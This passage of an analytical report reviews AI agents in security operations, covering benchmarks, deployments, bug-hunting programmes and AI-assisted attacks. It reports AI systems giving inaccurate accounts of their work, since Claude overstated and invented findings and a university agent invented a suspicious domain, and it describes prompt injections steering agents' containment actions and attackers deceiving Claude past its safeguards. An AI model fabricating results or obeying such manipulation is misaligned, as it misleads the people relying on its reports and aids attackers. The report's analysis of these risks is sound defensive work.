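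Bono concludes that people gain little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, since they tend to agree with it. But analysts in the trial caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Microsoft's product already closes cleared emails without showing them to an analyst, so analysts have no chance to catch these mistakes.

The trial's figures give a rough cost for that protection. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent flags 80% of the attacks, with 80% of its flags correct. It clears 882 emails, including about 24 attacks. Analysts would need about 27 hours to read all 882 and would find about 13 of the 24, or one every two hours. At $40 an hour, the invented wage from the previous section, each extra attack costs about $85 to find. That is cheap compared with a hijacked account, although analysts can find an attack among the flagged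 emails in under four minutes. The employee who reported the email was already suspicious, so the benefit depends mainly on whether colleagues received it too.

Bono also reports that closing the cleared emails brings no loss of protection. With the agent at 80% accuracy, the share of attacks found fell by an estimated 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. However, Bono had set out to check whether the share would stay within 3 points of the manual result, and the trial was too small to confirm that.

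### Models working alone on the evidence

In the simplest benchmarks, researchers give the model all the information it needs. One example is *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike. The team ran malware in a sandbox, an isolated test environment that records what a program does. A language model drafted multiple-choice questions about the records, and experts checked and edited every one. In a simplified example, the model must choose which of four Windows functions most strongly suggests that malware has inserted its code into another program. A second set of questions covers threat intelligence reports.

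A model gets a mark only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one. Random guessing would score under 1% on malware and about 2% on threat intelligence. The models scored 23% to 34% on the 609 malware questions and 43% to 53% on the 588 threat intelligence questions. Cyber Security News reported 15% to 28% for malware when the benchmark launched in September 2025, before a Microsoft team found a bug in its code. Deason and colleagues completed their tests before GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out, so even the corrected scores are a poor guide to current models.

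*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents find evidence, which an analyst must do before interpreting it. With help from Microsoft's security researchers, the team simulated eight attacks on a fictional company, Alpine Ski House, and collected its logs in 57 database tables. Each of the 589 test questions describes an alert and a few related details, then asks for a fact that the agent can find only by following a trail through the logs.

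In one example, the agent has to find an account's security identifier, a code that Windows uses to identify the account. Nobody tells the agent how the database is organised, so it first looks at the tables and their columns. It searches the sign-in records and finds the user's ID. It then tries two email logs, corrects its query when one fails, and finds the ID of a message. It uses that message to find the security identifier, which it submits. The reference solution is shorter, because the user ID alone is enough to find the answer, but the scoring doesn't penalise extra steps.

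A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the fact from the step just before the final answer, and 0.16 if it contains the fact from the step before that. An agent that submitted the user ID instead of the security identifier would get 0.4. Because unfinished investigations can earn partial credit, an average of 0.6 doesn't mean that the agent solved 60% of the cases.

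Scores have risen quickly. Among the models Wu and colleagues list that were available when the benchmark first appeared in July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 0.456. By October, Microsoft (2025) had reported 0.562 for GPT-5. In the latest version of the paper, from 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scores highest at 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 at 0.582. Both models are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

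Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests how well newer models find and patch software bugs. On 5 November, a model called Wonder led with 80.36%, and GPT-6 Sol had 77.98%. A model that scores well may still be unable to trace an intruder through a company's logs.

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of missing data. When they removed the alert tables, as if the attack had set off no alarms, the score of GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 0.260 to 0.213. With only the alert tables, it scored 0.459, partly because the questions come from those tables. An agent of this kind depends heavily on the conventional detectors that run before it. In a real SOC, it may also receive no logs at all from some systems.

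Models do much worse when they get no starting alert. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models between 75,000 and 135,000 Windows log records and asked for the exact times of the malicious events. This resembles threat hunting, the search for intruders who have set off no alarm. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for each of 13 attack tactics, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for five tactics and the other models for none.

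The 3.8% figure makes the model look worse than it would to a working analyst. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports that the same model found 46% of the evidence per tactic on average. A single attack step can produce thousands of similar log lines, and each would count separately in the 3.8% figure, even though an analyst who has found ten of them already knows about the attack.

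Chona and colleagues also used Sigma rules, which describe suspicious log entries in an open format, to determine the correct answers. Conventional software running the same rules should therefore find most of the events at almost no cost. For known attack techniques, the result is a good argument for running detectors first and agents afterwards, as Sophos does, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent can do once it has an alert.

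### Telling attacks from harmless alerts

The investigation benchmarks all contain an attack, so the agent never has to conclude that nothing is wrong, even though that is the right conclusion most of the time in triage.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests how well AI models distinguish real attacks from false positives in two sets of alerts. One set contains 50 of each, and the other contains 5 real attacks and 30 false positives. In both sets, GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false positives and caught most of the real attacks, and it clearly outperformed smaller models.

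Attacks made up half of the first set and one in seven of the second, but only 10 in 10,000 alerts in the previous section's base-rate example. The small number of harmless alerts is just as serious a limit. Even if a model classified all 80 correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate would run from 0% to 4.6%. At the upper end, the SOC in the example would get about 460 false alarms along with its 10 attacks. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand by the same method would take about 3,800 harmless alerts without an error.

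The test also makes the evidence easy to find, because each alert comes with a selected recording of network traffic. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a more realistic benchmark called ALERT-BENCH. The agent starts with one alert, searches a working SIEM platform for evidence and decides whether to escalate. This is close to what a Level 1 analyst does, but the attacks are still recorded, so the attacker can't react to the agent.

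### When the model can act

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gives the agent control over containment. An attack develops over 15 steps, from a phishing email through stolen passwords to an attempt to copy data out of the network. The agent can read logs, emails and alerts, and it can isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. Another language model plays the attacker, which can choose between some routes but has to follow the same sequence of stages. Some of the evidence contains prompt injections.

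Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each and counted the episodes in which a model took at least one wrong containment action.

| Model | Episodes in which it acted | Episodes with a wrong action | Wrong actions as a share of episodes in which it acted | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
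| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also acted against other targets, taking roughly four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. They took between 46% and 62% of their containment actions before fetching any trusted evidence about the target. The most effective prompt injections, which imitated ordinary security language, influenced the agent's actions in 15% to 25% of cases, while crude ones rarely worked.

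Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated, because it waited longer and took a wrong action in only 45% of episodes. Its lower error rate comes mostly from the 15 episodes in which it did nothing. When it acted, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 did. Every episode contained a real attack, so doing nothing let the intruder continue, and the scoring did not penalise that.

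This test deducts half a point for a wrong action, whether the agent blocks an obscure domain or isolates the company's payroll server. The difference in harm between such actions can decide whether an agent should act at all, as the comparison of an address block with a payment server showed. Barnes also did not have human analysts attempt the same episodes, so it is unclear how many mistakes they would make. The prompt listed every containment tool with an example of how to use it, which may have encouraged the models to act.

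### What the results mean for deployment

The trials mostly test AI as an assistant, with a person reading its work and giving the final answer. The results support letting an agent look things up and make recommendations. They don't show how well it would do unsupervised, since a good result may depend on analysts correcting it. The emails that Microsoft's agent closes by itself are a partial exception, and the main drawback there is that it clears some attacks by mistake.

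The benchmarks measure a model alone, usually in a simple program that lets it run queries. A commercial agent adds instructions, background on the customer and checks on the model's output, so it may do considerably better. Simbian, the company behind the threat-hunting benchmark, sells such additions and told Williams that it reaches 95% accuracy with them in customers' networks. That figure may be less impressive than it sounds, since software that dismissed every alert in the base-rate example would be 99.9% accurate.

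*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* concluded in May 2026 that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work. The *OpenSec* results support the same conclusion for containment, though stronger models have appeared since and may not make the same mistakes. The case against letting agents close routine alerts is weaker, as the base-rate example showed.

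A defender can get a more useful answer from an internal test, and Deason and colleagues also expect organisations to want one. A SOC could replay several thousand of its closed alerts in their original proportions, add simulated attacks, and count the agent's misses and false alarms. The test needs enough attacks as well as enough alerts, because an agent that catches all of 20 planted attacks could still have a true detection rate as low as 84%. It would have to catch about 73 in a row to show a rate of at least 95%. Some of the old alerts will be mislabelled because an analyst closed them by mistake, so a person should recheck every case where the agent disagrees with the record.

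## What has been observed in live security operations

In a working security operations centre, nobody knows beforehand which alerts come from real attacks, so researchers can seldom tell how often an AI is right. They can record what analysts ask it to do, how much of its work the analysts keep and how quickly the analysts close a case. Many of the figures come from companies that sell the AI or a monitoring service built on it.

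### What analysts asked a chatbot

eSentire, which runs a SOC for many customers, gave its analysts access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2023. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, examined 3,090 queries that 45 volunteers sent over the next ten months. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, funded the study.

Analysts most often asked for help with a command, which made up 31% of queries. An alert might contain a long line of code that ran on a customer's computer, and the analyst would paste it in and ask what it does. Another 22% of queries were about wording, such as making an incident report clearer, and 11% were about scripts and search patterns. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and kept the decisions for themselves.

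eSentire's setup of the tool made that outcome likely. GPT-4 had no connection to the SOC's systems or the internet, and analysts weren't allowed to give it confidential data. They had little reason to ask whether a login was hostile when the model couldn't look up the account's history. But when an analyst asked only what a command did, GPT-4 often also pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. Singh and colleagues classified only the questions, not the answers, so the 4% probably understates how much the model influenced verdicts.

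Use varied widely among the 45 analysts. One sent about 600 queries, while 34 were light users. Thirteen stopped within two months, most without signs of frustration, though one stopped after two wrong answers in a row. eSentire could truthfully have told a survey that its SOC used AI, even though most of these volunteers rarely did. Total use still grew, from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and interviews, which may show whether analysts delegate more as they get used to the tool.

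### An agent in a university SOC

Analysts can delegate more to an agent that has access to their SOC's own data. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes one that researchers built for a large university, where two of them worked as analysts for 14 months. The agent reads an alert, checks the outside address against threat intelligence services, finds the internal machine that contacted it and traces that machine to its owner. It then drafts the report that an analyst would otherwise write. It can't change anything on the network, and the model runs on the SOC's own hardware, so sensitive logs stay inside the university.

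Six experienced analysts used the agent on 108 real tickets between April and July 2026. They reused at least some of its text on 91% of the tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommendation on 69%. Based on the published totals, the verdicts break down as follows.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst decided benign | Analyst decided uncertain | Analyst decided malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
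| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In 34 of the 36 disagreements, the analyst's verdict was less severe than the agent's. Local knowledge explains many of these. Fifteen of the 26 "uncertain" tickets that analysts closed as benign concerned a service for making a private device reachable from the internet. Using such a service looks odd on most networks, but students at this university often do it, and the agent had no tool for finding that out.

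The researchers found one clear error among the seven tickets where the agent decided "malicious" and the analyst "benign". The alert's documentation cited a malware sample as an example, and the agent reported the sample as though it were on the user's computer. On another ticket, the agent invented a suspicious web domain. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from.

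Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts in the first row of the table. Nobody independently rechecked those tickets, so it's unclear whether the agent was right every time or analysts looked less closely at tickets it had cleared. The second explanation can't be ruled out, because in Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared.

The researchers estimate that the three heaviest users saved 30% to 50% of their time. One had estimated beforehand that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand, and closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the agent. Another took 20.6 minutes, against an earlier estimate of 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. Comparing measured times with estimates from memory is unreliable, and novices in Microsoft's Copilot trial greatly overestimated their savings. However, the measured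 times included interruptions, which would make the agent look slower than it was.

The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent. They gave it almost none in the first four weeks and 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four. One analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### Resolution times at Microsoft's customers

Microsoft has studied many more organisations, though its data are from 2024 and concern an assistant rather than an agent. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), all Microsoft employees, compared 89 organisations that had started using Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that hadn't. Their data covered 95,522 incidents over six months and included how long each took to resolve after an analyst opened it.

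They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. In an invented example, suppose the adopters' average fell from 100 minutes to 63 while the non-adopters' fell from 100 to 90. The estimated reduction would be 30%, because 63 is 30% below 90.

The actual estimate was also 30%, but only from the third month after adoption. Adopters were about 3% slower than expected in the first month and 13% faster in the second, though chance could explain both results. The third-month figure is also imprecise, since its standard error gives a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 51%.

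The method accounts for lasting differences between the two groups, such as adopters having always been faster, but not for other changes that happen at the same time as adoption. A SOC that receives a bigger budget might buy Copilot, hire two analysts and pay for training in the same month. If the new analysts took two months to become useful, resolution times would improve in the third month even if nobody opened Copilot. Bono and colleagues matched organisations by industry, country and number of Microsoft licences, among other things, but they had no data on budgets or staffing.

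Adopters may also be the organisations with the most to gain. The list price is the same for everyone, so a SOC that expects to save a lot of time is more likely to pay it. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate would then be too high for organisations that haven't adopted Copilot, even if Copilot caused the whole improvement. They also excluded organisations that had used it fewer than 200 times, which removes many that tried it and gave up.

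Some of the gain is probably real, because the 30% is close to the 23% Microsoft found in its randomised trial with professionals. But in these data, resolving an incident faster counts as an improvement even if the analyst gets it wrong.

### Services that close alerts without approval

Sophos runs a managed security service that watches the networks of 40,000 customers. Sophos (2026) reported in May that AI had closed 52% of the service's cases over the past year without human involvement. In cases that AI is allowed to resolve by itself, an automated response followed 89 seconds after the system created the case. Sophos describes two agents in the service that handle early triage and investigation.

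Sophos's main safeguard is to let the AI act alone only on common, well-understood cases, within boundaries that analysts keep adjusting. If the stakes are high, the attacker does something new, or the right response depends on the customer's business, an analyst has to decide first. This is close to the rule derived earlier, that an agent should act alone when a mistake would do little harm compared with a delay.

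But Sophos has not published an error rate. Montenegro (2026), in *Does Sophos’ Agentic SOC Data Change the MDR Conversation?*, calls the false-positive rate of its containment actions "the real test". Montenegro works for Futurum, a research firm whose clients include technology companies. The rate of missed attacks matters just as much, because no analyst looks at cases the AI has closed. Sophos could estimate it by having analysts recheck a random sample of those cases. If they found no mistakes in 1,000 cases, the true error rate would probably be below 0.4%.

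Sophos also doesn't give separate figures for what the AI did in the 52% of cases it closed. Dismissing a harmless alert and isolating an infected computer both count as closing a case. The 89-second figure excludes the time before the system created a case, when an intruder may already have been active. It also excludes the 48% of cases that people helped to resolve.

Sophos sells this service, so it benefits from reporting high automation and fast responses. It is more cautious in *AI Security 2026*, which says that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, cut investigations of known attack patterns from hours to minutes but don't replace the detection systems that find a single threat among billions of events. Sophos expects AI to provide "useful assistants, rather than autonomous operators" until it has a better memory of past incidents. That is hard to reconcile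 with the 52% unless most of those cases were routine and needed little knowledge of the customer.

A faster investigation doesn't always lead to a faster response. In an example from the same report, an AI recommends containment within minutes, but the customer's rules require a change request and a maintenance window, which can take up to 48 hours. The attacker can keep acting during that time. Customers who want an 89-second response therefore have to authorise some actions in advance.

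Intezer, which sells automated alert triage, also closes alerts without an analyst. The earlier figures for alerts set off by companies' own AI tools, a 685% rise and a 94.1% share of noise, come from Intezer's research. In one case, the installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program triggered ransomware warnings at several customers. One detection rule at one customer, set off by a programmer's coding agent, produced 55% of all alerts with a critical verdict.

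These figures measure how much customers' staff use AI, not how well AI defends those customers. They do show why a SOC might want to automate triage, which is what Intezer sells. The number of these alerts may have grown partly because Intezer gained customers during the period, although it reports that these alerts also rose every month as a share of all alerts.

Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically, flagged 12.9% for follow-up and sent 5.4% to an analyst. It judged only 79.8% to be benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, or about 1,400, after judging them suspicious or malicious. Customers may have approved the activity, for example, but Intezer doesn't explain why these alerts were closed. Nor does it report whether the closed alerts included any of the roughly 15 real attacks or the far more numerous genuine risks so, as with Sophos,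 outsiders can't tell how often the system is wrong.

### Agents that find and repair software flaws

Defenders also use AI to find flaws in software before attackers can exploit them. An agent's work is easier to check here than in alert triage. If an agent reports a flaw, an engineer can try the attack it describes and see whether the program fails. If the agent also writes a fix, the engineer can repeat the attack and run the program's usual tests before releasing the new version. A mistake at this stage wastes some time but harms no customer, whereas wrongly disabling an account locks its user out immediately.

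The best-known example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

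Anthropic has published an error rate for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious. Neither Sophos nor Intezer has published a comparable figure for closed alerts.

The people who maintain the software are more sceptical. In September, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, compared their ratings with the model's. Of the flaws both had rated, the model called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3% (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with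 Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Maintainers can reject a report because the bug is real but harmless, so these rejections don't contradict the 90.6%. But they show that a failure confirmed by running a test may not matter.

Flaws have been fixed much more slowly than they have been found. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By 9 November, VulnCheck had counted 37,966 findings in all, of which 217 were marked as fixed.

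That is a fix rate of 0.6%, which understates the project's usefulness. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported. The count of repairs may also be too low, since Garrity found 202 in Anthropic's detailed list in September, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier objects that Anthropic expects people to trust figures they can't check. Anthropic says it withholds details because they would help attackers until users have installed the repairs.

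Companies repair their own code faster because they don't depend on volunteers elsewhere. In the first three weeks of a separate Anthropic product, customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. For open-source projects, Anthropic has tried to save time by skipping its own review. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner that sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. The reports arrive sooner, but the maintainers have to check them.

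Adoption seems further along here than in SOCs, at least among large software makers. Anthropic announced about 150 more participants in June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that access widened again in October. These organisations had to meet Anthropic's conditions, so their number can't be compared with survey figures such as Flashpoint's 25%. They have given their agents less authority than Sophos has. An agent can find a flaw and propose a repair, but people usually decide whether to release it. They have time to decide because a patch can wait for review, while an intruder already inside the network may finish the attack before an analyst has read the alert.

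## What reported incidents show about fast attacks and failing agents

Defenders who want agents soon usually cite the speed of attacks. If attackers use AI to finish in hours what used to take weeks, a SOC that waits for a person to read every alert may respond too late. Those who urge caution can point to agents that went beyond their instructions, and to a faulty security update that crashed millions of computers in one morning.

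### How fast attacks have become

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software and investigates break-ins, measures "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first access and first move to another part of the network. Criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike describes the average as a 65% increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

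An analyst can do a lot in 29 minutes, but much of that time may be lost if no one is on duty or the right alert is buried in a long queue. The average may also make defenders' chances look better than they are. If half of intruders spread after 5 minutes and half after 53, the average is 29 minutes, but a team that needs 20 minutes to respond will be too late half the time.

The 27-second case is a poor argument for agents, because few agents could have stopped it. When Sophos's service resolves a case by itself, it responds 89 seconds after the system creates the case. Only a control already in place, or a script that runs in response to a single event, would have been quick enough. But spreading to a second machine is an early stage of an attack. The intruder still has to find something worth stealing, so a response after two minutes can prevent most of the damage.

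CrowdStrike links the shorter breakout times to AI and reports that attackers who use AI increased their activity by 89%. Its announcement doesn't compare breakout times with and without AI, so some of the acceleration may have other causes. For example, intruders who log in with stolen passwords can move quickly without AI.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one operation in much more detail. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tricked Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself,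 at times making several requests a second. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

People still made the main decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from exploring a network to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took five to twenty minutes. In both examples, the review added at most a sixth to the time Claude had spent.

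The best-known case of an autonomous attack included human approval, which barely slowed the attackers down. A defender's agent could likewise collect the evidence first and then ask a person for a quick decision. But attackers choose when to work and can have someone waiting to approve the next step, while a SOC has to be ready at any hour.

Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although models have improved a great deal in the year since. Attackers can tolerate such mistakes more easily than defenders can. A password that doesn't work wastes a few seconds of an intruder's time, and this campaign succeeded even though Anthropic could confirm break-ins at only a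 few of the targets. A defender who locks the wrong account, however, interrupts a colleague's or customer's work.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which AI agents got through a company's defences in less than 10 hours. Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimates that human specialists would have needed around two weeks. The attacker gained administrator control, keys to the company's cloud accounts and the use of its AI services, which the company paid for. The agents also left behind an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses.

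The two-week figure is an estimate, because no human team attempted the same attack. The agents would be at least 8 times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days, and about 34 times as fast if it means two weeks around the clock. In either case, a defender who expects several days between the first alert and serious damage would be badly wrong.

Some of the evidence that AI was used in this attack comes from the attacker, who mentioned it while negotiating the ransom and had a reason to seem formidable. Unit 42 also found its own evidence, including simultaneous calls to several AI models and files that the agents used to pass information to one another. How independently the agents acted is less clear. Unit 42 writes that the attacker used AI to breach the network "autonomously", but its diagram of the attack shows the human setting the objectives and making the important decisions.

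In a separate investigation, Unit 42 found a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to look for targets and start attacks without human help. But the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work.

### A test with no defenders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a more controlled test in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network called Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every time.

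Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, by the method used earlier for Flashpoint's figures. Even at that rate, the models could attack this network reliably. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

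AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI expected the network to remain difficult for much longer. In April, a model had completed an easier AISI test for the first time, on a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes how the Astra models approached Zero Energy by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this in its simulated networks before.

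The conditions of the test affected its difficulty in different directions.

| Condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| AISI planted no way into the network | Harder than its earlier tests |
| The models ran without their cyber safeguards | Easier than with the public version |
| Automated security controls ran, but no team watched or responded | Easier than a network with a SOC |
| A setup error gave the models access to internal systems at the start, though no login details | Easier, as if an intruder already had a foothold |
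| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Probably harder, because they couldn't look anything up |

The test's lack of a security team matters most for the question of defensive agents. A 15-hour run would give a staffed SOC many chances to intervene, if something raised an alert and somebody read it. AISI says the test doesn't show whether the models could have avoided detection. The NCSC thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If so, the result is most worrying for organisations that leave alerts unread overnight or over a weekend.

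An attacker also can't simply buy this capability for $168, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. Safeguards can fail, as they did when the spies deceived Claude, but they make misuse harder. The NCSC expects models with downloadable weights to catch up during 2027. Safeguards will matter less once that happens, because users can remove them from those models.

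The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some current British company networks, especially those that don't meet its security standards. But it warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### The call to introduce agents

In April 2026, the SANS Institute (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance and two other groups released an emergency briefing called "The AI Vulnerability Storm". It urges defenders to start using AI agents in their own work, because AI has cut the time between discovering a software flaw and using it in an attack from weeks to hours. The briefing lists 11 priority actions and includes material for explaining the danger to a company's board. Over one weekend, more than 60 people contributed to it and over 250 chief information security officers reviewed it.

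Experienced people could agree over a weekend that the problem was urgent, but they could not have tested in that time whether agents would solve it. The number of reviewers is therefore stronger evidence of concern among security chiefs than of the agents' quality.

Knostic says its chief executive, Gadi Evron, was the briefing's lead author. Knostic sells protection for AI agents, so its market grows when companies adopt more of them. But the contributors were varied and wrote in their own names. They include Bruce Schneier, who has criticised Anthropic for publishing figures about Project Glasswing that outsiders can't check, and Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cyber security agency.

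The briefing focuses mainly on software flaws, which call for a different response than an intruder already inside the network does. When a supplier announces a flaw, an agent can identify which machines run the affected program, test the patch on a spare machine and draft the change for an administrator to approve. This can save hours, and the agent doesn't need the authority to disable an account or disconnect a server. A team can therefore accept the briefing's argument about speed and still refuse to let agents contain attacks by themselves.

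SOCs also have good reason to start before attacks become more common, because preparation takes time. A SOC has to connect an agent to its data, test it on old alerts and learn which mistakes it makes. A team that waits until attackers have much better downloadable models in 2027 may have to give an agent authority to act before it has measured those mistakes. This favours starting trials now, with the agent limited to looking things up and making recommendations.

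After the espionage campaign, Anthropic similarly advised security teams to "experiment" with AI for SOC automation, threat detection and incident response, and to find out what works in their own environment. Anthropic sells the model that many of these teams would use, but its own investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the attack.

### Whether a fast attacker calls for an agent that acts alone

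Scripted automation can respond faster than an agent because a script has no reasoning step. Unit 42's first recommendation after the 10-hour attack is automated playbooks that revoke passwords, end login sessions and isolate cloud accounts at the same time. An analyst could start a playbook with one click, or a detection rule could start it for the few alerts that are almost never wrong.

Other measures work even if nobody notices the attack. In Unit 42's case, the agents found passwords that programmers had left in the company's code, and these let them get much further. Removing the passwords beforehand would have closed that route, however fast the attacker was. The attacker later tried to plant a hidden way back into the company's cloud systems, but a rule restricting changes to the relevant files blocked the attempt regardless of the agents' speed.

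The NCSC's reports from live attacks suggest that such measures would be widely useful. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* gives advice on attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. Yet the NCSC says that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the attackers' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. AI has made these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

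After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies lists the agency's three priorities for technical teams, none of which is to adopt an AI agent. Teams should remove systems from the internet where possible and patch the rest within hours, retire old systems that they can't patch or monitor, and strengthen everything else with better login security and tested backups.

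This advice is hard to follow. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that organisations had tolerated many of these weaknesses for far too long. Some lack the staff, and others depend on an old program that nobody dares to update. The number of patches is also growing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. An administrator can't install every patch at once, so an agent that identifies the most important fixes could make the conventional advice more practical.

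Patching also can't protect against a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. CrowdStrike reports that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, presumably meaning 42% of the exploited vulnerabilities it observed. In such cases, tighter access can still limit what an intruder reaches, and a person or a tool has to detect the intruder.

An agent has an advantage over a script when an attack unfolds unexpectedly. In the incident Unit 42 reported, the attacker had set up several ways back into the network, through different kinds of accounts and systems. A playbook written to close one of them would leave the others open. An agent could use judgement to follow the traces from system to system and list every route it found. A person could then check the list before a script closed all the routes at the same time.

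The case for letting the agent act alone is therefore narrower, and strongest when nobody is on duty, no script fits the attack, and the action is easy to undo. Isolating an ordinary employee's laptop at 3 a.m. may meet all three conditions, which fits the earlier rule about acting when delay would do more harm than a mistake.

The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. Its author, Dave Chismon, expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). If an attacker's agent crashes a hospital's server, the attacker loses one target, but a defender's agent that made the same mistake would harm the hospital it was meant to protect. Attackers can therefore let an agent try almost anything, while defenders who allowed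 the same freedom to match attackers' speed would take a much larger risk.

### Agents that exceeded their limits

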